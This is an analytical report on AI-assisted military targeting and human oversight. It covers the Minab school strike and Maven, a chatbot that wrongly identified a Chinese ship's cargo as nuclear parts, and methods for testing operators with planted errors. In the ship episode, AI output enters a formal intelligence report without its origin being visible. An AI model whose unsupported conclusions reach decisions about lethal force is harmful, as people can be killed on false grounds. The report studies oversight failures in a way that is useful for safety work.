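Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the strike on an Iranian girls' school. In May Centcom's commander told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

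By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published them. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March Centcom declined to say whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI in targeting during the war | Centcom's commander and other senior officials | Officially confirmed |
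| A US strike hit the school | The UN mission, and the initial US inquiry according to Reuters | UN finding, which the US has not publicly accepted |
| US records still listed the site as military | Unnamed officials, with satellite images showing the change of use | Press reports |
| Maven recommended the site, and some staff relied on it too much | Unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry | Press reports |
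| A person made the final decision to strike | The retired general David Petraeus, and Centcom's general description of its process | Inference |
| The strike would not have happened without AI | No published evidence | Unknown |

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The duty to verify applies whether or not software proposed the site.

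Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blame people. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since people failed to correct the database, and expecting software to find the mistake would also be a human error. Lawfare similarly blames the Defense Department rather than the use of AI. It also notes that a public dispute between the department and Anthropic prompted speculation that Claude might be partly to blame.

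The underlying mistake was an outdated record, which Maven did not create. Staff working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. Their slower pace might have given someone time to look at a recent image, but the published evidence cannot show whether anyone would have.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, CNN reported on 18 September 2026. According to CNN's sources, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

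The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Officials who received the report treated it like any other. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and called the operation off.

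All of this comes from unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the command did not respond to CNN, which could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government tool. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) repeats the same report, so it does not independently confirm the story.

If the account is accurate, a human check worked, but only just in time. The standard format kept readers from seeing that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion, which was a reason to doubt it. Requiring analysts to label AI contributions in every report would give later reviewers that information. The requirement would also have to cover summaries and rewritten versions, or the label could disappear the first time someone copied the text.

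### Options the commander never sees

If targeting software considers five possible targets and shows a commander only one, the commander can examine that target carefully and still not know about the other four. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap". He distinguishes it from automation bias because even a sceptical commander can't compare the recommendation with alternatives the software never showed.

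Rules about who may approve a strike do not solve this problem, because an officer with the right rank and legal advice may still be shown only one option. A rule that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, such as the one in the US directive on autonomous weapons, does not solve it either.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras to track people playing the opposing side. One of them left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system did not recognise him and moved that camera's footage down its list. After another sensor suggested he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the original footage was still available and a second sensor had given a reason to check it.

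Staff officers have always decided which options to leave out, because a commander cannot look at every building in a country. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a target is missing from the list, and may not get a reliable answer if software made the list. An omission also matters more if every reviewer uses the same list, because nobody can then notice it.

Minab does not quite fit Talbert's description. According to Bloomberg, the analyst's note was missing because it was in a separate database, and there is no evidence that Maven filtered it out. But the effect on the person approving the strike could have been much the same, since they were apparently not shown that the building might be a school.

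Staff can look for bad filtering by checking a random sample of the options the software discarded. If they examine 60 and find no serious mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the discards are serious mistakes. Among 4,000 discards, there could still be nearly 200 serious mistakes. This test works only if the software records what it discarded.

### When speed is worth having

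The military case for speed is strongest when a target is about to move or attack. A missile launcher may fire and kill people while staff are still checking records. Bloomberg reports that planners wanted the first strikes on Iran to paralyse its military before it could respond. Some also argue that a military slower than its adversaries risks defeat, an argument War on the Rocks considers incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

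Critics reply that an approval given too quickly may not be a decision. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls the system the latest technology to make war dangerously fast. It also quotes Anthony King, the author of a book on AI and war, who complains that writers treat AI as a technology and ignore its organisational side.

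The two sides disagree less about particular targets. Talbert accepts that missile defence may need to run at machine speed, but wants people to slow down for planned strikes with irreversible consequences. The Minab school was a fixed building whose appearance had changed years earlier. Surprise limited when the missiles could be launched, but an analyst could have examined recent satellite images of the school weeks before the war.

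Checking fixed sites early also gives reviewers more time for other targets. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 recommendations in the earlier example are fixed sites that staff have already checked. The 20 reviewers would then have 48 minutes for each of the other 300, which is more than the 30 they need. They would have to recheck any fixed site that might have changed, and some moving targets would disappear in less than 48 minutes. Even so, much of the time pressure comes from leaving checks until the campaign has started.

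Political leaders can create the same pressure by setting a date or demanding more targets. Procedures for reviewing individual strikes help little if the staff cannot ask for a shorter list. A commander therefore needs to tell political leaders how many targets the staff can properly verify, and the leaders have to accept that number as a limit.

### Changes to staff procedure and training

Talbert proposes several changes to how staffs work:

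- one person finds a target and another authorises the attack, as US forces already tend to do with targets that emerge during an operation;
- the software hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment;
- questioning a recommendation takes no more effort than approving it;
- the person authorising the strike explains in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now;
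- doctrine requires the software to show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty when the decision calls for them.

Talbert does not report a trial of these measures, so the evidence for them comes mostly from other settings. Having one person find a target and another approve it helps only if the approver has different evidence, as the experiment with pairs of students showed. Asking analysts for their own judgment before they see a score could stop the score from influencing them, but the West Point experiment cannot show whether it does, because all its participants answered before seeing advice. Having to explain a decision may make people more careful, although Talbert warns that the explanation could become a ritual. A commander could guard against this by asking what evidence would have changed the decision.

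The measures also take time. If they added five minutes to each 30-minute check, the staff in the earlier example could check 41% of recommendations instead of 48%. Better checks might justify that loss, but a commander would have to decide which recommendations go unchecked.

AI could do some of the checking. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a system that continually challenges recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and look for signs that a target is invalid. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but this does not show how many they had missed.

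A second AI system that read the same outdated record could repeat the mistake. It would be more useful if it compared the record with a recent image, or searched databases with no link to the main one. Staff would also need to know exactly what it checked, because adding a safeguard could strengthen their belief that the software will find every problem.

Training can give staff practice at this with seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to test whether operators catch them. An instructor might add a school to a target list using an old record that identifies the building as military, with recent images available to anyone who looks. Another exercise might include a confident report that a chatbot wrote from weak evidence, or leave out an important option. The target list has to be long enough to create time pressure, since a staff that catches the school among ten targets may miss it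 among 1,000. As in air-defence training, some of the strange-looking records should turn out to be correct.

### Finding out when a recommendation was wrong

Staff cannot judge how much to trust the AI's recommendations unless they learn which ones were mistaken. A successful strike can hide a mistake. If a missile destroys the intended building, staff know that it hit what they aimed at, but they do not know whether the building was a military one until someone finds out who was inside.

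After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up its capacity to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg's sources said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of the units doing this work. Staff across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. One person could not have reviewed more than a small fraction of the targets struck on the first day of the war, and the shortage would also make it harder to learn from those strikes afterwards.

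Investigators also need to know what part the software played. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in conflicts, asked about a death in US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The US military replied that it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without that information, nobody can compare the error rates of AI-assisted and other strikes, or tell operators when the software tends to fail.

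Counting only the errors that become public can make a staff overconfident. If 1,000 strikes produce one publicly known mistake, the known error rate is 0.1%, but the true rate may be much higher. Suppose investigators examine 100 of those strikes, chosen at random, and find two mistakes. The best estimate is then 2%, or about 20 mistakes in all, though the true number could be much lower or higher because the sample is so small.

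The Minab inquiry shows how slowly such information can arrive. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that military leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. In the version published by Egypt Independent, an official said that Centcom had received the investigation's findings in April but needed to look further because the failures went back years. Staff can learn from an investigation before the public sees it, and the changes to Maven suggest that some lessons reached Palantir. But analysts still choosing targets needed to know quickly whether other old records had the same fault.

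Staff could learn faster if the military kept a record of each recommendation as it went through the chain. The record would include the data the software used, the options it discarded, who checked the target and what they looked at. Investigators could later add what they found at the site. The War on the Rocks essay notes that the review of the Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If an AI system left no such record, the next review would be harder, and staff might keep trusting the system in situations where it had already failed.

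## What the rules require and how an operator's readiness can be tested

Staff can learn from a record of past mistakes where their software tends to fail, but not whether the operator on the next shift would catch a similar mistake. Most government and international rules on preparing operators require an organisation to provide training, but few require it to show that the training works.

### US rules on autonomous weapons

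The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

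Each military service must certify that it has trained its operators in what the system can do and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive sets no minimum hours, pass mark or date for a retest, and each service certifies its own training.

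Some weapons must meet a stricter rule. Before the department puts them into use, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that training, doctrine and displays "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. This comes close to requiring proof that the training works. But the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description when they fire automatically, so the stricter rule probably would not apply to the kind of system that shot down the F-18 in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases. The service must still certify its operators when the exemption or waiver applies.

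Targeting software such as Maven may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapons. The boundary is unclear because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out and ranking targets.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The provisions above come from the 2023 edition and could change in a new one. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment.

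The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to develop and implement an AI curriculum for national security staff, covering what current systems can do and where they fall short. It requires standard methods for testing AI systems, but not for testing the people who take the course.

Other Pentagon policies put more weight on speed. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adoption at "wartime speed", according to ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate autonomous weapons. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The text isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a person currently starts each action, but in future systems AI would start actions while a person monitors them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human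 is always in the loop for critical decisions. If practice does move towards monitoring, the services will have to certify operators for monitoring, a different job that people tend to do badly.

The offices that could check this have lost staff or never had enough. The directive relies on DOT&E, the operational test office, to judge whether the weapons that office oversees have passed realistic tests. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Hegseth ordered DOT&E's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 in May 2025, though staffing later partly recovered.

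The Pentagon division that helps manage education on responsible AI was allowed to hire ten people from 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office study reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office, which audits the government for Congress, also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

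Some recent statements put more emphasis on results. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up counter-drone weapons includes the principle that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists training among the conditions for this. But the memo's deadlines apply to approvals, such as ten days for a legal review. In October the officials leading a new programme for autonomous weapons promised that their systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They want the department to choose which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in exercises and combat. Neither statement explains how to measure an operator's judgment.

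### International, British and European rules

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding statement from 2023, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under its training provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train both the people who operate military AI and those who approve its use. These people should understand a system's capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

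A UN group of government experts has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 draft, since revised, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require a test, but the clause does not specify one.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. A 2024 directive makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for making sure the organisation follows the policy.

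The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, a duty the European Commission later sought to soften. For high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The design must help those people stay aware of automation bias and let them override the system. These duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by late 2026.

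The Act is more specific about software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with Skitka's pairs, though, both people could accept the same false match.

| | Who needs preparing | In what | To what standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators and commanders | The system's abilities and limits, doctrine, procedures | "Appropriate" judgment | The service, plus senior officials for some weapons |
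| US memorandum NSPM-11 | Relevant national security staff | Using AI within the rules, and its limits | Not specified | Not specified |
| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | Its abilities and limits, automation bias | "Sufficient" understanding | Each state |
| UN draft, May 2025 | Left to states | Measures against automation bias | "As much as possible" | Each state |
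| UK defence policy | Relevant people | AI systems and their outputs | "Appropriate" understanding | A senior officer in each organisation |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Staff using AI, and overseers of high-risk systems | AI literacy, oversight | "Sufficient" literacy, "necessary" competence | National regulators |

Texts that cover hundreds of systems can hardly set one pass mark for all of them. Someone has to define "appropriate" as a number for each system, but none of these provisions clearly assigns that job.

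### What an airline pilot has to show

A pilot must pass a practical test to get the type rating needed to fly a particular model of airliner. Under US rules, an airline captain must then pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or approved simulator training about halfway between. Examiners grade some manoeuvres against numerical limits, such as staying within 100 feet of a target height and 10 knots of a target speed. The examiner may work for the airline but needs the regulator's approval. A pilot who fails can have more training and try again, but cannot fly passengers until they pass.

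Israel's Patriot force similarly took operators off alert duty if they failed a periodic examination. Directive 3000.09 has no rule this definite. It requires new tests of a weapon's software after changes but not of its operators, even though an update can change where the software makes mistakes. An operator's certificate could apply to one software version and expire with a major update, much as a pilot's rating for one aircraft model does not cover another.

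Airline checks can miss gaps in a pilot's readiness. The 747 pilots who handled familiar emergencies perfectly often struggled when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. A test of independent judgment therefore has to include mistakes the operator has not seen before.

### A test with planted mistakes

Examiners could build such a test by planting errors. For example, they could give an air-defence operator 200 tracks whose true identities the examiners know. The software would label 180 correctly and 20 wrongly, with some airliners labelled as missiles and some missiles labelled as friendly aircraft. The examiners would also add a few threats that the software never marks.

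The operator should have the same second sources and distractions as on a normal shift, and part of the test should come late in the shift. Staff who review recommended targets have to receive the list at the pace they would face in a campaign.

For each track, the examiners record what the operator decided, what evidence they looked at and how long they took. The examiners need to count both kinds of mistake, as the example of two hypothetical operators shows.

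| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Right labels rejected, out of 180 | 54 | 2 |
| Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 in service | 1 | 2 |
| Right labels rejected per 1,000 in service | 297 | 11 |

The last two rows assume that one label in 100 is wrong in service. Operator A would score higher on a test that counted only seeded errors. For every 1,000 labels in service, A would stop one more wrong label than B but would also reject 286 more correct ones. Commanders should decide before the test whether that is worthwhile, based on the harm each kind of mistake would do. The Pentagon's directive supports counting both kinds, because its definition of minimising failures specifically rules out achieving safety by never attacking anything.

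An answer that comes too late should count as a failure even if it is right. Recording response times would also help lawmakers set rules about how quickly decisions may be made. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. If tests showed that operators needed 40 seconds to consult a second source, a five-second minimum would let them approve an attack before they had time to check.

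The people who test operators should not report to those who run the training. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that, under the Pentagon's new programme, one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. If it also tested operators, it would be assessing its own training while under pressure to deploy.

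### How much a perfect score proves

An operator who misses a share *p* of errors will catch all *n* errors seeded in a test with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that each error is caught or missed independently of the others. An operator who misses one in ten therefore has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30 errors in a 30-error test.

A perfect score on a test with 30 errors rules out miss rates above about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, because an operator with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of errors gives a quick estimate of this limit.

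| Seeded errors, all caught | The true miss rate could still be | Length of test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 1 hour |
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |

The test times are based on one minute per track and one wrong label in every ten. Making half the labels wrong would cut the longest test to ten hours, but operators would soon learn to suspect every label. Missing one wrong label in 30 would raise the limit from 10% to about 15%.

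No service is likely to test every operator for 50 hours, but a shorter test can still find the weakest ones. A test with 20 errors would take a little over three hours, and operators would pass if they missed no more than one. Someone who misses one error in 50 on average would pass 94% of the time, while someone who misses one in five would pass only 7%.

A person who misses one in ten would still pass 39% of the time, so one test is not enough. If operators took a fresh version every six months, this person would have about a 2% chance of passing four in a row. The good operator would have a 78% chance, so more than a fifth of good operators would fail at least once in two years. A service would therefore need to offer retraining and another attempt, as airlines do, without treating one failure as proof of incompetence.

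### Combining results from many crews

A service can reach 300 errors sooner by pooling results from several crews. If 20 crews each face 15 different errors and nobody misses any, the average miss rate is probably below 1%. That result is useful evidence about a course or a new version of the software, but it does not show that any one crew is reliable. A crew that misses one error in ten would have about a 21% chance of catching all 15, and its weakness would hardly change the average.

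Results from the same crew also tend to be alike, because its members share instructors, habits and fatigue. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors each crew faces and *r* is the correlation between results within a crew. If *m* is 15 and *r* is 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, so the 300 results give about as much information as 125 independent ones. The limit on the average miss rate then rises to about 2.4%.

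Testing every crew on the same 15 errors would weaken the evidence further. The results would show whether crews can catch those 15, but little about whether they can catch other mistakes the software might make. Crews might also tell each other the answers. Examiners need a large stock of cases, including errors the course never covered, and should report the results for these untaught errors separately.

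### Operators who know they are being tested

People pay more attention when they know someone is assessing them. An announced test therefore shows what operators can do at their best, which may be much better than what they do on a quiet night.

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and shows the screener afterwards that the picture was planted. Screeners cannot tell in advance which bags are tests, so the results reflect their ordinary work more closely than if they knew. They also get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive.

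An air-defence unit could plant errors in long exercises, on equipment that cannot launch anything, without telling crews when to expect them. Planting a false missile on a console that can fire would be reckless, as the false alarm from a test tape in 1962 suggests. A targeting staff could plant errors in a copy of its target list that has no connection to the strike orders.

Commanders can then compare results from the two kinds of test. If crews catch 95% of errors in an announced examination and 80% in the middle of a long exercise, commanders should plan for them to miss at least one in five. Even 80% may be too high an estimate for a real shift, because the exercise contains more errors and crews know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

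## What training cannot make up for

A crew that misses one planted error in five may be well trained and already performing nearly as well as people can. Practice does little to improve some of the abilities needed to supervise a machine, and some systems give even a skilled operator no way to use their skill. Critics of human oversight argue that organisations leave faults in the system that they should have removed, and rely on operators to make up for them.

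### Why people stop noticing on a long watch

In 1943 the British air force had the psychologist Norman Mackworth study why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

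Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but that urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. People may get worse at telling a target from everything else, become more reluctant to report one, or briefly stop looking. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found that the ability to distinguish targets declined in most of them. Critics reply that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is already near zero, growing reluctance can only increase missed targets, which wrongly shows up as a loss of ability in the usual calculation.

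The remedy depends on why people report fewer targets as a watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate describe one account in which people start out expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. If that account is right, planting extra targets might help a missile crew more than a lecture on staying alert.

The fall is also less general than the laboratory work suggests. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of real work, with mixed results. Wartime radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45. But in a later study, 16 operators watching live air traffic mixed with simulated data showed no decline. Airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, taking breaks when they wanted, caught as many planted threats as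 those who worked for 20 minutes. Norwegian specialists found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then studied 360 specialists reading the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The specialists' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read 200 women's images without a substantial break, a task that took most of them more than two hours. By the end they recalled 3.2% of women for further tests, down from 4.7% at the start, and raised fewer false alarms.

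These specialists set their own pace and made roughly one decision a minute. Around 1% of the women had cancer, so a specialist would come across a case every hour or two. A missile crew might watch for months without a real attack. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, links the vigilance decrement to rare targets and undemanding tasks, conditions that fit a quiet night in air defence better than mammography. Commanders can shorten watches and give operators regular decisions to make, but these measures change the job more than the operator's skill.

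### Hawley's doubt about "adequately trained" crews

After decades of work on Patriot, Hawley was "no longer sure" what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thinks people are very poor at staying watchful and at maintaining the broad picture they need to decide when to intervene. He writes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

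He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems too unreliable to leave alone but automated enough that people lose touch with what they are doing. Like Bainbridge, he doubts that simulators can prepare people for the extreme situations where their skill matters most.

Hawley nevertheless lists a high level of user expertise among his three requirements for using such systems prudently. The other two are accepting that the system can be wrong and developing it so that engineers can revise the design as they learn. He therefore treats training as necessary but insufficient. His experience can't show how much the best possible training would achieve, because the Army never trained most Patriot crews the way he recommended.

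### Why safety engineers rank training last

Safety engineers prefer removing a hazard to teaching people to live with it. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the available measures from most to least preferred. The examples show how the ranking might apply to Patriot.

| Measure, most preferred first | Possible example for Patriot |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard through design | Make the software unable to attack anything in the height and speed range of crewed aircraft |
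| Change the design to reduce the risk | Narrow the criteria for a missile so that fewer aircraft match them |
| Add a safety device | Block firing until an operator consents |
| Add a warning | Sound an alarm if readying a launcher would let it fire by itself |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Teach crews to doubt a label and check it |

A narrower set of criteria works on every shift, however alert the crew is, whereas a procedure works only if someone remembers it and carries it out correctly each time. The standard therefore advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill someone.

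Removing a hazard can create another. A Patriot battery that could not attack anything resembling an aircraft would also be unable to stop enemy aircraft and some cruise missiles. Engineers can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but they still have to compare the drawbacks of each measure.

### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. False readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

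Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and stop it with an existing procedure. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, the fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had several problems to sort out at once.

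A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the movement in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. Guidance for the safety assessment assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had also not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to know it existed.

Knowledge could make a difference. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but could not turn the manual wheel that should have raised the nose. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better handling might have helped, since they had left the engines at high power and the speed made the wheel harder to turn. But the procedure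 was hardest to carry out in the kind of emergency that required it.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often and how far it could move the nose. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again. Regulators relied on both design and training, whereas Boeing had originally relied on an untested assumption about pilots instead of a safer design.

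### The collision of the USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen navigation system had a backup mode that let people at different stations take over the steering. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reports in *Machine Failing*, a study of software and military accidents, that the captain had become used to running the system in this mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. The backup mode also removed safeguards.

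According to the NTSB, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. When the crew moved the speed controls to the next station, they also moved the steering there without realising it. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The crew then tried to slow the ship, but the controls for its two propellers were not linked and only one slowed at first, which made the ship turn more sharply. It hit the tanker about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

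Better training might have prevented the accident even with these controls, since a sailor who knew the system well could have checked which station was steering. The Navy found that some sailors on watch had come temporarily from a ship with different controls and had too little training on the *McCain*'s. The NTSB also found that the people on the bridge were acutely tired.

However, the NTSB concluded that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident and ignored fault notices because the displays were hard to interpret. Ding adds that the technical documentation was poor, so even a diligent crew would have struggled to learn the system.

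The Navy later changed both the controls and the training. It gave bridge officers more simulator practice and added ship-handling assessments to their careers. It also surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and announced in August 2019 that it would add physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. Because the Navy changed both, a better safety record would not show which change caused the improvement.

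### Accidents that begin in software development

Ding argues that accidents like this begin years earlier, when a military buys and develops its software. Under the waterfall model, officials write detailed requirements, contractors build to them, and operators try the result near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. As a result, displays can be confusing, hazards that only users would notice can go undetected, and known problems can remain because nobody has the time or money to fix them.

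The Aegis display on the *Vincennes* is one of his examples. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its developer RCA who had used earlier systems in combat, wanted it to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. It did not, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, which made a mistake like the crew's more likely. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

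Investigators tend to focus on the people who used the system last. The 153-page official report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding found that it had not held the people responsible for the software to account.

He also cites a study of military aviation accidents in which early concept work accounted for 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions. This supports involving operators early, but the figure doesn't measure how many accidents those decisions cause.

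Ding's cases are three accidents and one success, all American. He did not compare accident rates across many systems, so he cannot show how much safer another way of developing software would have been. The *McCain* case also fits several explanations, since poor development, weak training and fatigue all contributed. His argument is most persuasive where operators or engineers had pointed out a problem and the development process gave them no practical way to get it fixed.

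### When a human check protects a bad system

If an organisation can satisfy its critics by adding a human reviewer, it has less reason to correct the system. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they called for oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. The policies could therefore make a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for harm.

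Green's explanation includes working conditions as well as human limitations. The Ford School (2025), where he teaches, quotes him as saying that human overseers work to "a tight schedule" and have many cases to handle.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the decision through a democratic process. A secret weapons programme could not follow this process exactly, but it could give the evidence to independent testers and legislators.

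Green's survey covered civilian government, where an official may have days to consider a case, but his argument about false reassurance also applies to weapons. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) uses the false report about a Chinese ship to argue that leaving the final decision to people offers limited protection if AI has given them the wrong information. Removing the human reviewer would not correct that information, though. Green objects to accepting a system because it has a reviewer, without finding out whether the reviewer can do the job.

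### What crews can do before the next redesign

Commanders often have to keep using a flawed system until it can be fixed. The Navy announced its new throttles two years after the *McCain* collision, and still had to install them ship by ship. Regulators kept the 737 MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing corrected it, but a country under missile attack can't switch off its air defences. Training and doctrine may be the only protection available in the meantime.

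Written rules can forbid uses that the design does not support. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Government auditors traced the failure to the computer's clock, which counted in tenths of a second but lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each count. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

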